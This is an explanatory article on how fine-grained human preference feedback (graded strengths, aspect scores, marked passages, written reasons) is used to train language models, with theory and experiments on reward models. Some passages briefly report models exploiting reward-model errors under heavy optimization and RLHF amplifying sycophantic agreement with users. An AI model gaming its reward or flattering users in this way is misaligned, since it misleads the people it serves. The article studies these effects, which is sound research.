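# Which language model tasks benefit from fine-grained user preference feedback

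## Kinds of feedback and kinds of task

Preference feedback is information about how much people like a language model's answers. A language model writes by predicting the next word or word fragment, which it learns to do from a large body of existing text. This training teaches it to imitate but does little to make useful answers more likely than useless ones, so developers train it again on people's judgments of what it wrote. They need these judgments because many goals are hard to express as a formula. *RLHF Deciphered* (Chaudhari, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2024), a survey of the method, gives the example of a user who wants something funny. It is very hard to write a test for whether the model has succeeded, but people can still react to the joke.

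A binary rating, such as a thumbs up or thumbs down on a single answer, carries one bit of information, enough to record a yes or a no. A pairwise comparison, in which someone picks the better of two answers to the same prompt (the request typed into the model), also carries one bit. Fine-grained feedback carries more, since it may record how much better an answer is, in which respect, in which passage, or why. Giving this detail takes the rater more time, and how much it helps plausibly depends on the task.

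### From judgments to training

The standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (OpenAI, 2022) describes an influential version, used to train InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. Contractors first wrote good answers to prompts, and the language model GPT-3 learned to imitate them. The contractors then ranked between four and nine of the model's answers to each prompt, and a second model, the reward model, learned from these rankings to score answers. Finally, the language model answered new prompts, the reward model scored the answers, and reinforcement learning made the language model more likely to give answers that scored well.

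A ranking of nine answers breaks down into 36 pairwise comparisons, and the reward model learns from the pairs. What links a pair of scores to a person's choice is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952. If s(A) and s(B) are the scores of two answers, then

P(A preferred to B) = exp(s(A)) / (exp(s(A)) + exp(s(B)))

If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the formula gives A a 73% chance of winning the comparison. Only the difference between the scores matters, so scores of 102 and 101 also give 73%, while a difference of 2 gives 88%. Training adjusts the reward model to make people's actual choices as probable as possible. The penalty for each comparison is the negative logarithm of the probability the formula gave to the actual choice. In this example, the penalty is 0.31 if the rater picked A and 1.31 if the rater picked B.

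This calculation doesn't use the strength of a preference, so a rater who finds A far better contributes the same bit as one who only slightly prefers it. Scores move far apart only when choices over many similar pairs agree.

The reward model only approximates people's preferences, and a language model can exploit its mistakes. Developers therefore subtract a penalty from the reward that grows as the language model drifts from its starting point. OpenAI's *Learning to summarize with human feedback* varied the strength of that penalty. Summaries improved with light optimization but eventually got worse as optimization increased. Under heavy optimization, one summary of a man's question about taking up gymnastics turned into garbled abuse.

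Two later methods drop the separate reward model. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the language model directly on the pairs. DPO scores each answer by how much more probable the model now makes it than a frozen copy of the model did, then puts those scores into the Bradley–Terry formula. *KTO* (Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, 2024) introduced Kahneman–Tversky optimization (KTO), which uses single answers labelled desirable or undesirable instead of pairs. KTO pushes the scores of desirable answers above a shared reference point and those of undesirable answers below it, along a curve that flattens at both ends so that extreme examples have little effect.

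Results for KTO are a reason to doubt that richer data must train better models. Ethayarajh and colleagues found that it matched or beat DPO on models from 1 to 30 billion parameters, although it was trained only on a good-or-bad label for each answer, without the pairings between answers. They attribute this partly to noise, since real raters contradict one another and KTO tends to ignore examples that fit badly. They expect DPO to do better when preferences are clean and consistent. Most of the binary labels came from splitting up existing preference pairs, so the study does not show how well KTO learns from thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings given by users.

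Much of the detail that raters give never reaches the model. Describing common practice in his textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Nathan Lambert shows comparison scales with five and eight steps, and notes that developers using the eight-step scale still reduced it to a binary signal for the reward model. The simplest recipe that Ethayarajh and colleagues offer for using scores with KTO is similar. It labels answers above a chosen threshold desirable and those below it undesirable, and gives extreme scores more weight. Some loss functions use the size of a preference directly, but the presence of a five-point scale in a dataset doesn't prove that anyone used all five points in training.

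### Four kinds of detail

Feedback can be finer than one bit in strength, in aspect, in location or in reason.

A graded preference records how strongly a user prefers one response to another, as well as which one they prefer. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), participants chose among "A much better", "A slightly better", "about the same", "B slightly better" and "B much better". Three days later, ten of them judged 75 of the same pairs again without seeing their earlier choices. They chose the same side 73.9% of the time when their first verdict had been "much better", and 58.6% of the time (17 of 29 cases) when it had been "slightly better". The sample is small, but it suggests that a strength label also gives some indication of how reliable the choice is. The researchers then tested their models only on the strong preferences.

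Aspect ratings score each part of quality separately. For OpenAI's *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), contractors rated summaries from 1 to 7 on coverage (how much of the important content survives), accuracy (whether the original supports each statement), coherence, and overall quality. A single overall score would hide the difference between a fluent summary that contains a false sentence and a clumsy but accurate one.

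Knowing where the faults are matters more as answers get longer. A pairwise comparison covers the entire text, and the resulting reward comes only once, at the end. *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training* (2023) describes this signal as sparse for long answers and adds that raters struggle to compare two texts overall when each has its own mixture of faults. Span feedback avoids that comparison because raters judge marked passages instead.

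A written reason is the most open-ended of the four. Chaudhari and colleagues imagine a model that has produced a humorous story about two people in a certain profession, which a rater then marks as inappropriate. The mark alone does not identify whether the problem was humour in general, jokes about professions, or jokes about individuals, but one sentence from the rater would. Writing a comment takes longer than choosing a preference, though only about three times as long in the summarization study they cite. Comments are also harder to use, because they have no obvious place in the Bradley–Terry formula.

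These kinds of detail are independent. InstructGPT's contractors answered eleven yes-or-no questions about an answer, including whether it contained made-up facts or gave harmful advice, so their feedback covered many aspects but gave only a yes or no on each. A reader can highlight a sentence without explaining why, or call an answer "much better" without knowing which passage made it so. A result about one kind therefore does not carry over to another. If a five-step scale fails to improve a model, marked passages may still help, and vice versa.

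Studies often combine kinds of feedback, which makes their results harder to interpret. Readers in *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (2025) could mark a passage they liked and pick a reason from a list, such as "states a useful fact" or "flags an important caveat or potential pitfall". A gain from such data could come from the location, the reason or both.

### Three kinds of task

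A checkable task has an answer that someone can test against a known result, with a proof checker or by running a program's tests. An open-ended task has many good answers, and people differ on which they prefer. *Beyond Distribution Sharpening* (2026) makes the usual distinction between tasks where correctness has a definitive ground truth and tasks with subjective criteria, such as beauty or creativity, where the reward has to come from human feedback or a model that imitates it.

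Many requests fall between these two. *Right in the Right Way* (2026) argues that verifiable correctness captures only part of what makes an output good. In a mixed long-form task, such as a summary or a researched explanation, the answer contains both checkable claims and matters of taste. Tasks with a single right answer can be a small share of ordinary use. In the prompt dataset for InstructGPT's reward model, 45.6% of prompts asked for generated text such as stories, 11.2% for brainstorming and 4.2% for summaries, while only 2.6% asked questions to be answered from a supplied text. Those prompts came from customers of an early OpenAI service, so the figures are a rough guide to what people ask now.

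Training results show this division. In *Where and What to Reward?*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on the same questions twice, once with an automatic check of the final answer and once with a reward model. The two versions' mathematics scores were within 1.5 points of each other. On AlpacaEval 2, a test of open-ended conversation, the version trained with the reward model won 47.8% of comparisons, and the one trained with the automatic check won 35.1%. A language model judged which answer was better in each comparison, so human judges might produce a different gap.

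Three requests illustrate the kinds of task. Someone asks for the date of the Battle of Hastings, and the model answers 14 October 1067, which is a year late. Someone asks for a toast for a sister's wedding and gets a warm one with a joke about a former boyfriend. Someone asks for a plain summary of ibuprofen's side effects and gets a readable one with the false claim that the drug is safe to take with blood thinners. For each request, the model also produces a second answer without the fault. The table shows feedback a rater might leave.

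| Form of feedback | Date of a battle (checkable) | Wedding toast (open-ended) | Side effects of a medicine (mixed long-form) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binary rating | Thumbs down | Thumbs down | Thumbs down |
| Pairwise comparison | Second answer | Second answer | Second answer |
| Graded preference | Second much better | Second slightly better | Second much better |
| Aspect rating (out of 5) | Accuracy 1 | Warmth 5, humour 2, length 4 | Accuracy 2, completeness 4, clarity 5 |
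| Span feedback | Marks "1067" | Marks the joke | Marks the sentence on blood thinners |
| Written feedback | "It was 1066." | "Cut the joke, his name still upsets her." | "Blood thinners raise the risk of bleeding. Put that first." |

The top two rows are identical across the tasks, but the one-bit rating leaves out different information in each. For the battle, a reference book could restore almost all of it. No reference book records that the name in the toast upsets the bride, and a different family might have laughed. A thumbs down also counts against the toast's warmth, which the rater liked. For the medicine summary, the aspect scores separate a dangerous error from good plain writing, and the marked sentence shows where the error is, but a rater has to know about blood thinners to supply either. A reader who doesn't know may well give the summary a thumbs up.

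### Users, annotators and AI raters

Feedback on an answer can come from the user who asked for it, an annotator hired by a developer, or another AI model.

Users mostly give minimal feedback, such as clicking thumbs up or down or choosing between two answers that a chatbot shows side by side. They also comment on answers in their replies. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) examined later turns of real conversations for comments on the model's previous answer and labelled them at several levels of detail, from whether a turn contained any feedback, to whether the feedback was positive or negative, to which of four types of complaint it made.

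Annotators do most of the human work. OpenAI hired about 80 contractors for the summarization project and about 40 for InstructGPT, and Lambert writes that professional workforces generate the datasets for the most popular models. Even with instructions and training, annotators disagree. InstructGPT's contractors agreed with one another on 72.6% of comparisons. The InstructGPT researchers acknowledged that their contractors might also misread what users intended, because the contractors had not written the prompts.

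AI raters are cheaper than human raters, and Lambert reports that many new teams use them or ready-made reward models instead of human data. AI raters also readily give detailed feedback. For *UltraFeedback* (2023), GPT-4 scored answers from 1 to 5 on separate aspects and wrote critiques. In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026), Claude Opus 4.1 played the role of an expert judging short stories, reasoning at length about each story's merits before giving a score out of 100. Repeated scores for the same story had a standard deviation of 4 to 5 points.

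Preference labels depend partly on who gives them. Jha (2026), in *Whose Gold?*, examined 2,885 comparisons on which two crowdworkers agreed with each other and two screened experts also agreed with each other. The two groups preferred opposite responses in 9.2% of them. Three judge models agreed with the crowdworkers more often than with the experts, by 3.7 to 6.9 percentage points, and Jha could not establish why. The disagreements between the groups cancelled out when the labels were used to rank six models, but they may not cancel out in training a reward model, which learns from individual comparisons.

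AI models also can't reliably predict what the public responds to. *Too Good to Be Real?* (Zhang, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) studied 1.17 million answers from Reddit, the question-and-answer site Quora, and its Chinese counterpart Zhihu. Language models writing for a more enthusiastic audience added claims, evidence and step-by-step argument, but the answers that real readers upvoted stood out for feeling and memorable phrasing. Forum votes depend on who sees a post and are not ratings of a chatbot, but the mismatch is a reason for caution, especially on open-ended tasks.

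Most experiments on fine-grained feedback use annotators or AI raters rather than users. An annotator fills in a five-point scale and three aspect scores because the job requires it, and an AI rater does so because it is instructed to. A user who asked for a wedding toast may fix the draft and leave without rating it. These experiments can show that detailed feedback improves a model, but evidence from users is needed to tell whether they would provide such feedback and do so as carefully.

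## What theory says about the value of finer feedback

In theory, more than one bit of feedback might help for three reasons. Finer labels can be less noisy, record how much an improvement matters, and show which part of a long answer led to the judgment. Each argument has its own assumptions and applies to different tasks.

### Noise in the labels

Suppose 80% of people would prefer answer A to answer B. A developer who asks one person gets a label of 1 (A is better) or 0 (B is better), but the reward model should learn 0.8. Over many comparisons the errors average out, but each comparison costs money. *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* (Liu, Pan and colleagues, 2024) analyses the effect of also allowing labels in between, such as 0.5 for a tie or 0.75 for "slightly better".

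Liu and colleagues make one assumption about raters, that their labels are unbiased. For any pair of answers A and B, the average label must equal the share of the population that prefers A, though individual raters can be far off. They compare this to a contest that Francis Galton described in 1907, in which 787 guesses at the weight of an ox averaged 1,197 pounds and the true weight was 1,198. Binary labels meet the condition if raters are a random sample of the population and report their own choice. A label such as "slightly better" has to stand for a number, so Liu and colleagues suggest telling annotators that it means 75% of people would prefer that answer.

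Training changes very little. If P is the probability that the Bradley–Terry formula gives to A winning, and z is the label, the penalty for a comparison is

−z log P − (1 − z) log(1 − P)

When z is 1 or 0, this is the penalty that reward models already use. Otherwise it is a weighted average of the penalties for the two outcomes. For scores of 2 and 1, where those penalties were 0.31 and 1.31, a label of 0.75 gives a penalty of 0.56. The penalty is lowest when P equals z, so a label of 0.75 pulls the two scores towards a gap of about 1.1, while a plain win for A pushes them apart without limit.

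Because the penalty is linear in z, only the average label matters in the long run. All unbiased labels therefore give the same population loss (the average penalty over every possible comparison), however many levels they have. With unlimited data, a reward model trained on binary labels would be as good as one trained on a hundred-point scale, but finer labels may require less data. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) reports a test consistent with this account. Noise changed 33.6% of 300,000 comparison labels, and the results still followed the same trend as with clean labels, but a little less tightly. The researchers suspect that more samples are needed for the noise to average out.

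Liu and colleagues prove their result using Rademacher complexity, a measure of how well a family of models can fit pure noise. To calculate it, one attaches a random plus or minus sign to each training example, finds the model whose penalties line up best with those signs, and averages the result over many random draws. A high value means a model could do well on its training data by luck, so a lower value gives a tighter guarantee that training performance will carry over to new comparisons.

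The theorem is that unbiased labels with any number of levels have a Rademacher complexity no higher than that of unbiased binary labels. This is because a binary label is equivalent to a finer label randomly rounded to 0 or 1, and the rounding adds noise but no information. For example, if each 0.75 were replaced with a 1 with probability 0.75 and a 0 otherwise, and the other levels were rounded in the same way, the results would be distributed exactly like binary labels.

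The theorem doesn't show how large the gain is, but the variance of the labels (their average squared distance from the mean) gives a rough idea. The table shows the best case, in which raters use only the two levels on either side of the true share. For example, if the levels are 0, 0.5 and 1 and the true share for A is 80%, 60% of raters would choose 1 and 40% would choose 0.5.

| Share of people who prefer A | Variance, two levels | Variance, three levels | Variance, five levels |
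|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.16 | 0.06 | 0.01 |
| 98% | 0.020 | 0.010 | 0.005 |

A developer would have to average 16 binary votes on the same pair to match the precision of one five-level label at 80%, but only about four at 98%. The absolute benefit of moving to five levels is also a tenth as large at 98%, because binary labels already have little noise there.

The arithmetic suggests that finer strength labels should help less on checkable tasks, where informed raters mostly agree, than on open-ended tasks, where tastes differ. But the five-level figures hold only if someone who loves answer A still chooses a label close to the population's split. If raters with firm tastes choose only the ends of the scale, 80% of them choose 1 and 20% choose 0, and the variance stays at 0.16 however many levels the scale has. Raters may well hedge between two similar summaries, but they are less likely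 to hedge over a joke that some people love and others hate.

Adding levels to a scale that already has more than two also doesn't guarantee an improvement. Suppose people split evenly between two answers. On a three-level scale, every rater can choose 0.5, so the variance can be zero. A scale with four evenly spaced levels has no tie option. The closest levels to 0.5 are one third and two thirds, so the variance is at least 0.028.

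### How much an improvement matters

Training changes a model's answers to many prompts at once, and some may get worse as others get better. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (Whitfill and Slocum, 2025) tracked 100 examples through a DPO run and found that 27% ended with a higher loss than they started with, even though the overall loss fell. Whether such a trade-off is worthwhile depends on how much each answer matters, which a comparison does not record.

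In Whitfill and Slocum's main example, model A avoids a dangerous medical error on one prompt, and model B has the better style on two others. Model B wins two of the three comparisons. But if avoiding the error is worth 100 and each style improvement is worth 0.2, model A is far better overall.

No algorithm that uses only comparisons can always pick the best available model. The proof uses two prompts, such as a medical question and a request for a poem, and two models that are identical except that the first gives the better medical answer and the second writes the better poem. Suppose two developers agree about which answer is better on each prompt, but one cares more about the medical question and wants the first model, while the other cares more about the poem and wants the second. They would fill in every comparison identically, so the algorithm must give them both the same model,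 and one of them gets the wrong one.

More data wouldn't help, because the two developers would still give matching answers to a million comparisons. But the proof depends on a limit to what training can achieve. If a third model could combine the better medical answer with the better poem, both developers would want it, and comparisons would be enough to identify it. The problem arises when training can't produce such a model, for example because it has to keep the model close to its starting point.

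A reward model turns comparisons into numerical scores, but the gaps between scores reflect how often people choose one answer over another, not how much better they think it is. Correcting an obvious spelling mistake and correcting dangerous medical advice might each win 98% of comparisons. The Bradley–Terry formula would then give both corrections a gap of 3.9, nearly three times the gap for one that wins 80% of the time. Whitfill and Slocum add that a typical dataset contains only one comparison of any given pair, so these frequencies are not observed.

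Counting wins can mislead even when choice frequencies reflect value. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) proves that answers agreeing with the user can win nearly all comparisons and still be worse on average. As an invented example, suppose answers that disagree score 0, while 95% of agreeing answers score 5 and the other 5% score −200. Agreeing answers then win about 94% of comparisons, but their average score is −5.25.

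This is consistent with Liu and colleagues, who want to learn what share of people prefers each answer. Enough binary labels will reveal that share, but fewer finer labels may be needed. Whitfill and Slocum want to find the model that a developer would prefer overall, and even exact shares would not be enough to identify it. A finer scale therefore doesn't automatically meet their objection. If raters use "much better" to mean that almost everyone would agree, they will apply it to the spelling correction as much as to the medical one.

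Whitfill and Slocum propose asking raters how much they would pay to get the better answer instead of the worse one. Training then fits the gap between the two answers' scores to this amount. They prove that this finds the best available model if the data cover every prompt and pair of answers, the stated amounts are accurate, and an extra dollar is always worth the same to the rater. Training on amounts also did better in their experiments, some of which used simulated preferences. An ordinary five-point rating would not meet the theorem's conditions, because a 5 is not necessarily worth five times as much as a 1.

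Other gaps in comparison data are easier to fill. *Learning Correlated Reward Models* (2025) proves that pairwise comparisons cannot identify correlations between preferences, such as whether people who like one answer also tend to like another. Asking raters to pick the best of three answers is enough to identify these correlations.

The argument from importance applies wherever some mistakes are more serious than others, including on tasks that can be checked automatically. An automatic check gives a wrong drug dose and a wrong battle date the same failing mark. The argument should be weakest for a model with one narrow use, where every prompt matters about equally.

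### Which part of the answer earned the rating

A thumbs down on a ten-sentence explanation leaves ten possibilities if exactly one sentence is wrong, and 1,023 if any number could be wrong. Working out which of many steps produced a result is called credit assignment. Span feedback does this directly by marking the faulty part. With only an overall rating, the faulty part has to be inferred from patterns across many answers, such as lower ratings for those that contain a particular false claim.

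In principle, a model can learn the value of individual steps from total rewards, much as a shopper could work out the price of each item from the totals on enough different receipts. *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (Jia, Rakhlin and Xie, 2025) compares process supervision, which gives a reward for every step, with outcome supervision, which gives only the total. It proves that with good coverage, meaning that the data include often enough the situations and choices a good model would encounter, learning from totals is harder only by a factor that grows as a power of the number of steps, not exponentially. The result extends to pairwise comparisons and to DPO.

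This condition is hard to meet with language models. The situation at each point is the entire text so far, so two answers share no situations once their wording diverges. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that covering individual steps in this setting amounts to covering whole answers, which can be exponentially harder. Real reward models generalize between similar passages, so the difficulty in practice is probably smaller than this worst case.

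Even with good coverage, longer tasks need more data. Ren and Xie (2026), in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, studied tasks with H steps, each with a reward between 0 and 1. A learner that sees only the total reward needs on the order of H⁴/ε² examples to get within ε of the best possible total. They prove that no method can improve on this rate. With a reward for every step, the known lower limit is H³/ε². Making a task ten times longer multiplies the data by 10,000 in the first formula and by 1,000 in the second. Ren and Xie attribute the extra factor of H entirely to combining many rewards into one label. Their guarantee for pairwise comparisons depends on length in the same way, apart from constants set by the comparison model.

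In those formulas, an answer's value is the sum of the values of its parts. A proof is different, because one bad step makes it invalid. Ren and Xie show that when all H steps must succeed, learning from outcomes alone may take on the order of 2^H examples. The worst case resembles a lock that opens only when all H switches are in the right position. Twenty switches have about a million settings, and a failed attempt doesn't show which switches are wrong. If each switch clicked when it was in the right position, one pass along the row would open the lock.

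*The Critical Horizon* (Emadi, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion for chains of reasoning and for factory production. Each later step blurs the difference between a good and a bad earlier one, so the final outcome contains exponentially less information about steps further back. In one example, if a factory tests 10,000 finished wafers and each stage preserves at most 85% of the signal, the final tests can expose faults up to about 47 stages back. Testing ten times as many wafers would extend this range by only 14 stages. An intermediate inspection restarts the count of stages, and this is the theoretical case for feedback on separate passages.

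The scores for separate steps also have to be combined by a suitable rule. If each of 100 steps independently has a 99% chance of being right, 99 will be right on average, but the chance that all are right is 37%. As Emadi points out, training on the sum of the scores rewards reasoning that is mostly correct but invalid.

These results make long tasks with checkable answers look like the best candidates for fine-grained feedback, but people don't have to supply it. A developer with an automatic check can restart the model from a given step many times and count how often it reaches the right answer. Jia and colleagues prove that rewarding each step for how much better it is than the model's average choice at that point leads to the same best behaviour as rewarding the outcome. This method needs an automatic test of the final result, and no such test exists for a wedding toast or for the readability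 of a medicine summary. The case for detailed feedback from people is therefore strongest for long answers that a program cannot check. There is almost no case for it when the answer is a single fact, such as the date of a battle, because only one part can be wrong.

### When raters are wrong

More precise labels do little to reduce bias. Suppose informed readers would prefer response A to response B 80% of the time, but raters are drawn to B's confident tone and prefer A only 60% of the time. If 100 people give binary labels to this pair, the expected squared error of their average is 0.0424, and 0.04 of that comes from the bias. Five-level labels would reduce the total to 0.0402 at best.

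Finer scales can also add bias, because someone has to turn each verbal rating into a number, which a binary choice doesn't require. *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* (Liu et al.) puts "slightly better" at 75% in its proposed instructions, 80% in its simulated five-level labels, and 60% in its plain-language summary for the 2025 ICML machine learning conference. If raters mean 60% and the developer enters 75%, every such label exaggerates the preference.

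Amounts of money need adjusting too, since one rater may say five dollars where another would say one. Whitfill and Slocum divide each rater's amounts by that rater's standard deviation. This removes differences in generosity, but it would also shrink the amounts from someone who happened to see more serious errors. They hired five labelers, who agreed about 67% of the time on a small shared set.

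Raters may also miss the difference that matters. An even vote can mean that two answers are equally good or that one contains a mistake few people notice. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) calls the second case "hard because hidden". Its model multiplies the true difference between two answers by an attention factor before applying the Bradley–Terry formula. A large difference that gets little attention then produces the same votes as a small one that gets a lot, and no number of votes is enough to distinguish them. The information in each label falls with the square of attention, so if raters give a tenth as much attention, it takes about 100 times as many labels to learn which answer is better.

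Uneven attention can even reverse a ranking. Suppose A is the best of three answers, B is second and C is worst, but raters notice the gap between B and C much more readily than the other gaps. A beats each of the others in 60% of comparisons, and B beats C in 88%, so the majority is right about every pair. But with 100 comparisons of each pair, B wins 128 times in total and A only 120, so the Bradley–Terry model gives B the higher score.

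Xing looked for signs of such distortion in 15,001 votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare answers from different models. The best single set of scores left 4.2% of the variation in the log odds unexplained, compared with about 2.5% expected from chance alone. The excess was largest for coding prompts, which may take more attention to judge. The loss of information was small, though. Pooling votes from different people and prompts can also produce this pattern, so inattention was not necessarily the cause.

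A five-point scale would not expose a mistake that raters overlooked. They would choose "about the same", and the ordinal model would treat that as an exact label of 0.5. Asking them to mark false sentences might make them read more closely, but they would still have to recognize which sentences are false.

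## Experiments with graded preferences

Researchers have tried several rules for how a rater's label of "slightly better" or "much better" should change the training calculation. The choice of rule can affect the result as much as having the label at all.

### From a phrase to a penalty

Suppose a reward model gives the accurate summary of ibuprofen's side effects from the earlier example a score of 2 and the summary with the false claim a score of 1. The plain Bradley–Terry penalty for this gap of 1 is 0.31, whether the rater called the accurate summary much better or only slightly better.

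One way to use the strength is to subtract a margin m from the gap:

penalty = −log σ(gap − m)

Here σ(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−x)), which turns a gap into a probability as the Bradley–Terry formula does. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports that Meta tried margins from 0 to 3 for its Llama 2 models. If "much better" has a margin of 3, the gap of 1 counts as −2, as if the model had scored the worse summary higher, and the penalty rises to 2.13. If "slightly better" has a margin of 1, the penalty is 0.69.

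*HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) introduced scaled Bradley–Terry, which multiplies the plain penalty by m instead. One "much better" pair then has the same effect as three copies of a "slightly better" pair. The two rules differ most when the model already ranks a pair correctly by a wide gap. At a gap of 6, the margin rule pushes the scores of a "much better" pair apart about six times as hard as the scaled rule.

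Soft labels, as in the method of Liu and colleagues, give the probability that one answer is preferred instead of treating the preference as certain. Regression doesn't use probabilities. If a rater would pay 3 dollars to get the accurate summary instead of the other, the penalty is the squared difference between 3 and the gap between the model's current scores for the two summaries. Regression can also use a rating of a single answer, in which case the penalty is the squared difference between that rating and the model's score.

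| Rule | Penalty if "much better" | Penalty if "slightly better" | Gap with the lowest penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain Bradley–Terry | 0.31 | 0.31 | No limit |
| Margin (3 or 1) | 2.13 | 0.69 | No limit |
| Scaled (3 or 1) | 0.94 | 0.31 | No limit |
| Soft label (0.95 or 0.75) | 0.36 | 0.56 | 2.9 or 1.1 |
| Regression on money (3 or 1 dollars) | 4.00 | 0.00 | 3 or 1 |

Developers usually pick these numbers by hand. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) spaces its margins equally by default. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) describes a scheme with weights of 10, 3 and 1, in which a "much better" pair counts ten times as much as a "slightly better" one. Some developers avoid choosing numbers by discarding data. Liu and colleagues report that when training Llama 3, Meta asked annotators for four levels of preference strength,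 then merged the top two and dropped the other two.

Afsharrad and colleagues object that none of these rules comes from a model of how people choose a preference strength. Their alternative learns cut points along with the scores, so nobody has to decide whether "slightly better" means 60% or 75%. A score difference between the first and second cut points might correspond to "slightly better", for example, and one beyond the last cut point to "much better". Accuracy barely changed even when the researchers shifted every label by one level, because the cut points moved too.

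### Simulated raters and ties

Liu and colleagues tested their theory using a reward model with 27 billion parameters in place of people. The model scored both answers in each pair, and they converted the difference between the scores into a probability that the first answer was better. They then rounded this probability at random to one of the two nearest levels on a scale with two, three or five levels. They trained two small models, a Llama with 1 billion parameters and a Gemma with 2 billion, on each version of the labels.

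Going from two preference levels to five raised accuracy on unfamiliar data from 76.7% to 81.0% for Llama and from 82.4% to 85.8% for Gemma. Most of the gain came from adding a tie option, since three levels already gave 80.2% and 85.8%. Accuracy on held-out pairs from the training dataset barely changed, rising from 93.3% to 93.7% for Llama and staying at 93.7% for Gemma.

This is close to a best case for finer labels. The simulated raters were unbiased by design, and they always hedged when the probability was near the middle. The unfamiliar data came from RewardBench, a test in which reward models pick the better of two answers. The 27-billion-parameter model led that test's public ranking at the time, so the small models were learning from a model that already did well on the test, and finer labels gave them more of what it had learned. Human raters' judgments may be less precise.

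A second experiment varied the share of ties among 32,768 training pairs. With a quarter of the pairs tied, accuracy on familiar data rose from 92.2% to 93.4% for Llama and from 93.6% to 94.7% for Gemma. On unfamiliar data, Llama did best with 75% ties and Gemma with 25%, but some mixtures did worse than training without ties. Training only on ties failed because a model can satisfy every tie by giving all answers the same score.

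Ties had a clearer effect on overconfidence. The researchers also measured the distance between each model's predicted probabilities and those of the 27-billion-parameter model. For Gemma, this distance fell from 6.48 to 0.60 when a quarter of the pairs were ties. Ties pull scores back together after wins treated as certain push them apart, so developers who discard ties lose this correction as well as the data.

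### Strength ratings from people

For HelpSteer2-Preference, Wang and colleagues at NVIDIA collected ratings and graded preferences for the same answers. Annotators rated each answer for helpfulness and four other qualities, then chose the better of two answers and said whether it was slightly better, better or much better. They could not choose a tie. Three to five people judged each pair, and the researchers averaged the three most similar judgments. They removed the 10% of pairs where those three were far apart and the 22% whose average rounded to zero, which left 6,766 pairs for training.

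This cleaning raised agreement from a moderate 0.49 to 0.88, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. It probably made the strength labels more reliable, but it also removed many of the pairs on which tastes differ. Results from the cleaned data may therefore provide little evidence about open-ended tasks where people disagree strongly.

The team trained reward models from a 70-billion-parameter Llama and tested them on the four parts of RewardBench. Chat compares good answers with bad ones, and hard chat compares great answers with good ones. Safety tests judgments about when a model should refuse a request, and reasoning compares correct and incorrect answers to math and coding problems. The table shows the percentage of pairs each model ranked correctly.

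| Training rule | Chat | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain Bradley–Terry | 97.5 | 80.3 | 90.5 | 97.9 | 91.5 |
| Margin | 98.0 | 78.5 | 94.6 | 94.8 | 91.5 |
| Scaled | 97.8 | 83.5 | 93.2 | 96.0 | 92.7 |
| Regression on helpfulness ratings | 97.2 | 84.2 | 94.6 | 95.8 | 93.0 |

Scaling by preference strength scored 3.2 points higher than plain Bradley–Terry on hard chat and 2.7 points higher on safety, but 1.9 points lower on reasoning. This fits the idea that preference strength helps separate two decent answers but adds little when one is wrong. However, when the team started from the model trained on helpfulness ratings, scaling improved reasoning too, from 95.4% to 96.7%, and hard chat from 82.9% to 85.7%.

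RewardBench is also a flawed test of reasoning. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) point out in *HelpSteer3-Preference* that the benchmark's correct math answers appear in a box while the incorrect ones follow a heading, so a reward model could learn to tell them apart by layout.

The annotators for HelpSteer2-Preference also wrote reasons for their choices, but these helped less than the preference strengths did. A model trained to write a justification before choosing an answer averaged 88.1% accuracy, while one trained only to name the better answer averaged 90.0%. The justifications raised accuracy on hard chat from 80.0% to 82.2% but lowered it on reasoning from 90.9% to 84.9%. The researchers suspect that reasons written about general conversation don't transfer well to specialized subjects such as mathematics and code.

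Better reward-model scores also don't guarantee better answers. When the team used the plain, margin and scaled rules in DPO, the models scored 52.8, 52.6 and 52.9 on Arena-Hard, a set of 500 difficult prompts graded by a judge model. These differences are well within the margin of error of nearly 3 points. Reinforcement learning with the team's best reward model reached 85.0. That reward model was trained on preference strength, but the language model's training method was also different, so preference strength doesn't necessarily explain the improvement.

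### Differences between tasks

Afsharrad and colleagues give a more recent breakdown by task. They trained three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on two NVIDIA datasets, HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3, and tested them on RM-Bench, where the worse answer may contain an error of only one word. The table shows accuracy averaged over the six combinations of model and dataset, where guessing would give 50%. The last row uses the version of learned cut points that did best in their experiments.

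| Training rule | Chat | Mathematics | Code | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Margin | 66.6% | 55.4% | 51.6% | 77.7% |
| Scaled | 66.6% | 55.5% | 50.8% | 75.1% |
| Soft label | 62.3% | 54.7% | 50.9% | 71.6% |
| Learned cut points | 66.2% | 54.8% | 51.9% | 82.2% |

Scores differed between rules by about one point on mathematics and code, but by nearly 11 points on safety. All the rules scored close to chance on code, so these models may have been too weak to recognize the errors, however they used the strength labels. The table compares only ways of using these labels, so it can't show how much the labels themselves helped. In a separate comparison using HelpSteer2 data and the Llama model, learned cut points made 282 errors on RewardBench, compared with 433 for plain Bradley–Terry.

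None of the three hand-set rules was reliably best. Among them, scaled training had the highest RewardBench average in three of the six combinations, soft labels in two, and margins in one. Learned cut points beat all three rules in half of the combinations. Model size also mattered. Scaling beat margins on the 70-billion-parameter Llama in HelpSteer2-Preference, but margins beat scaling by 80.2% to 75.7% on an 8-billion-parameter Llama.

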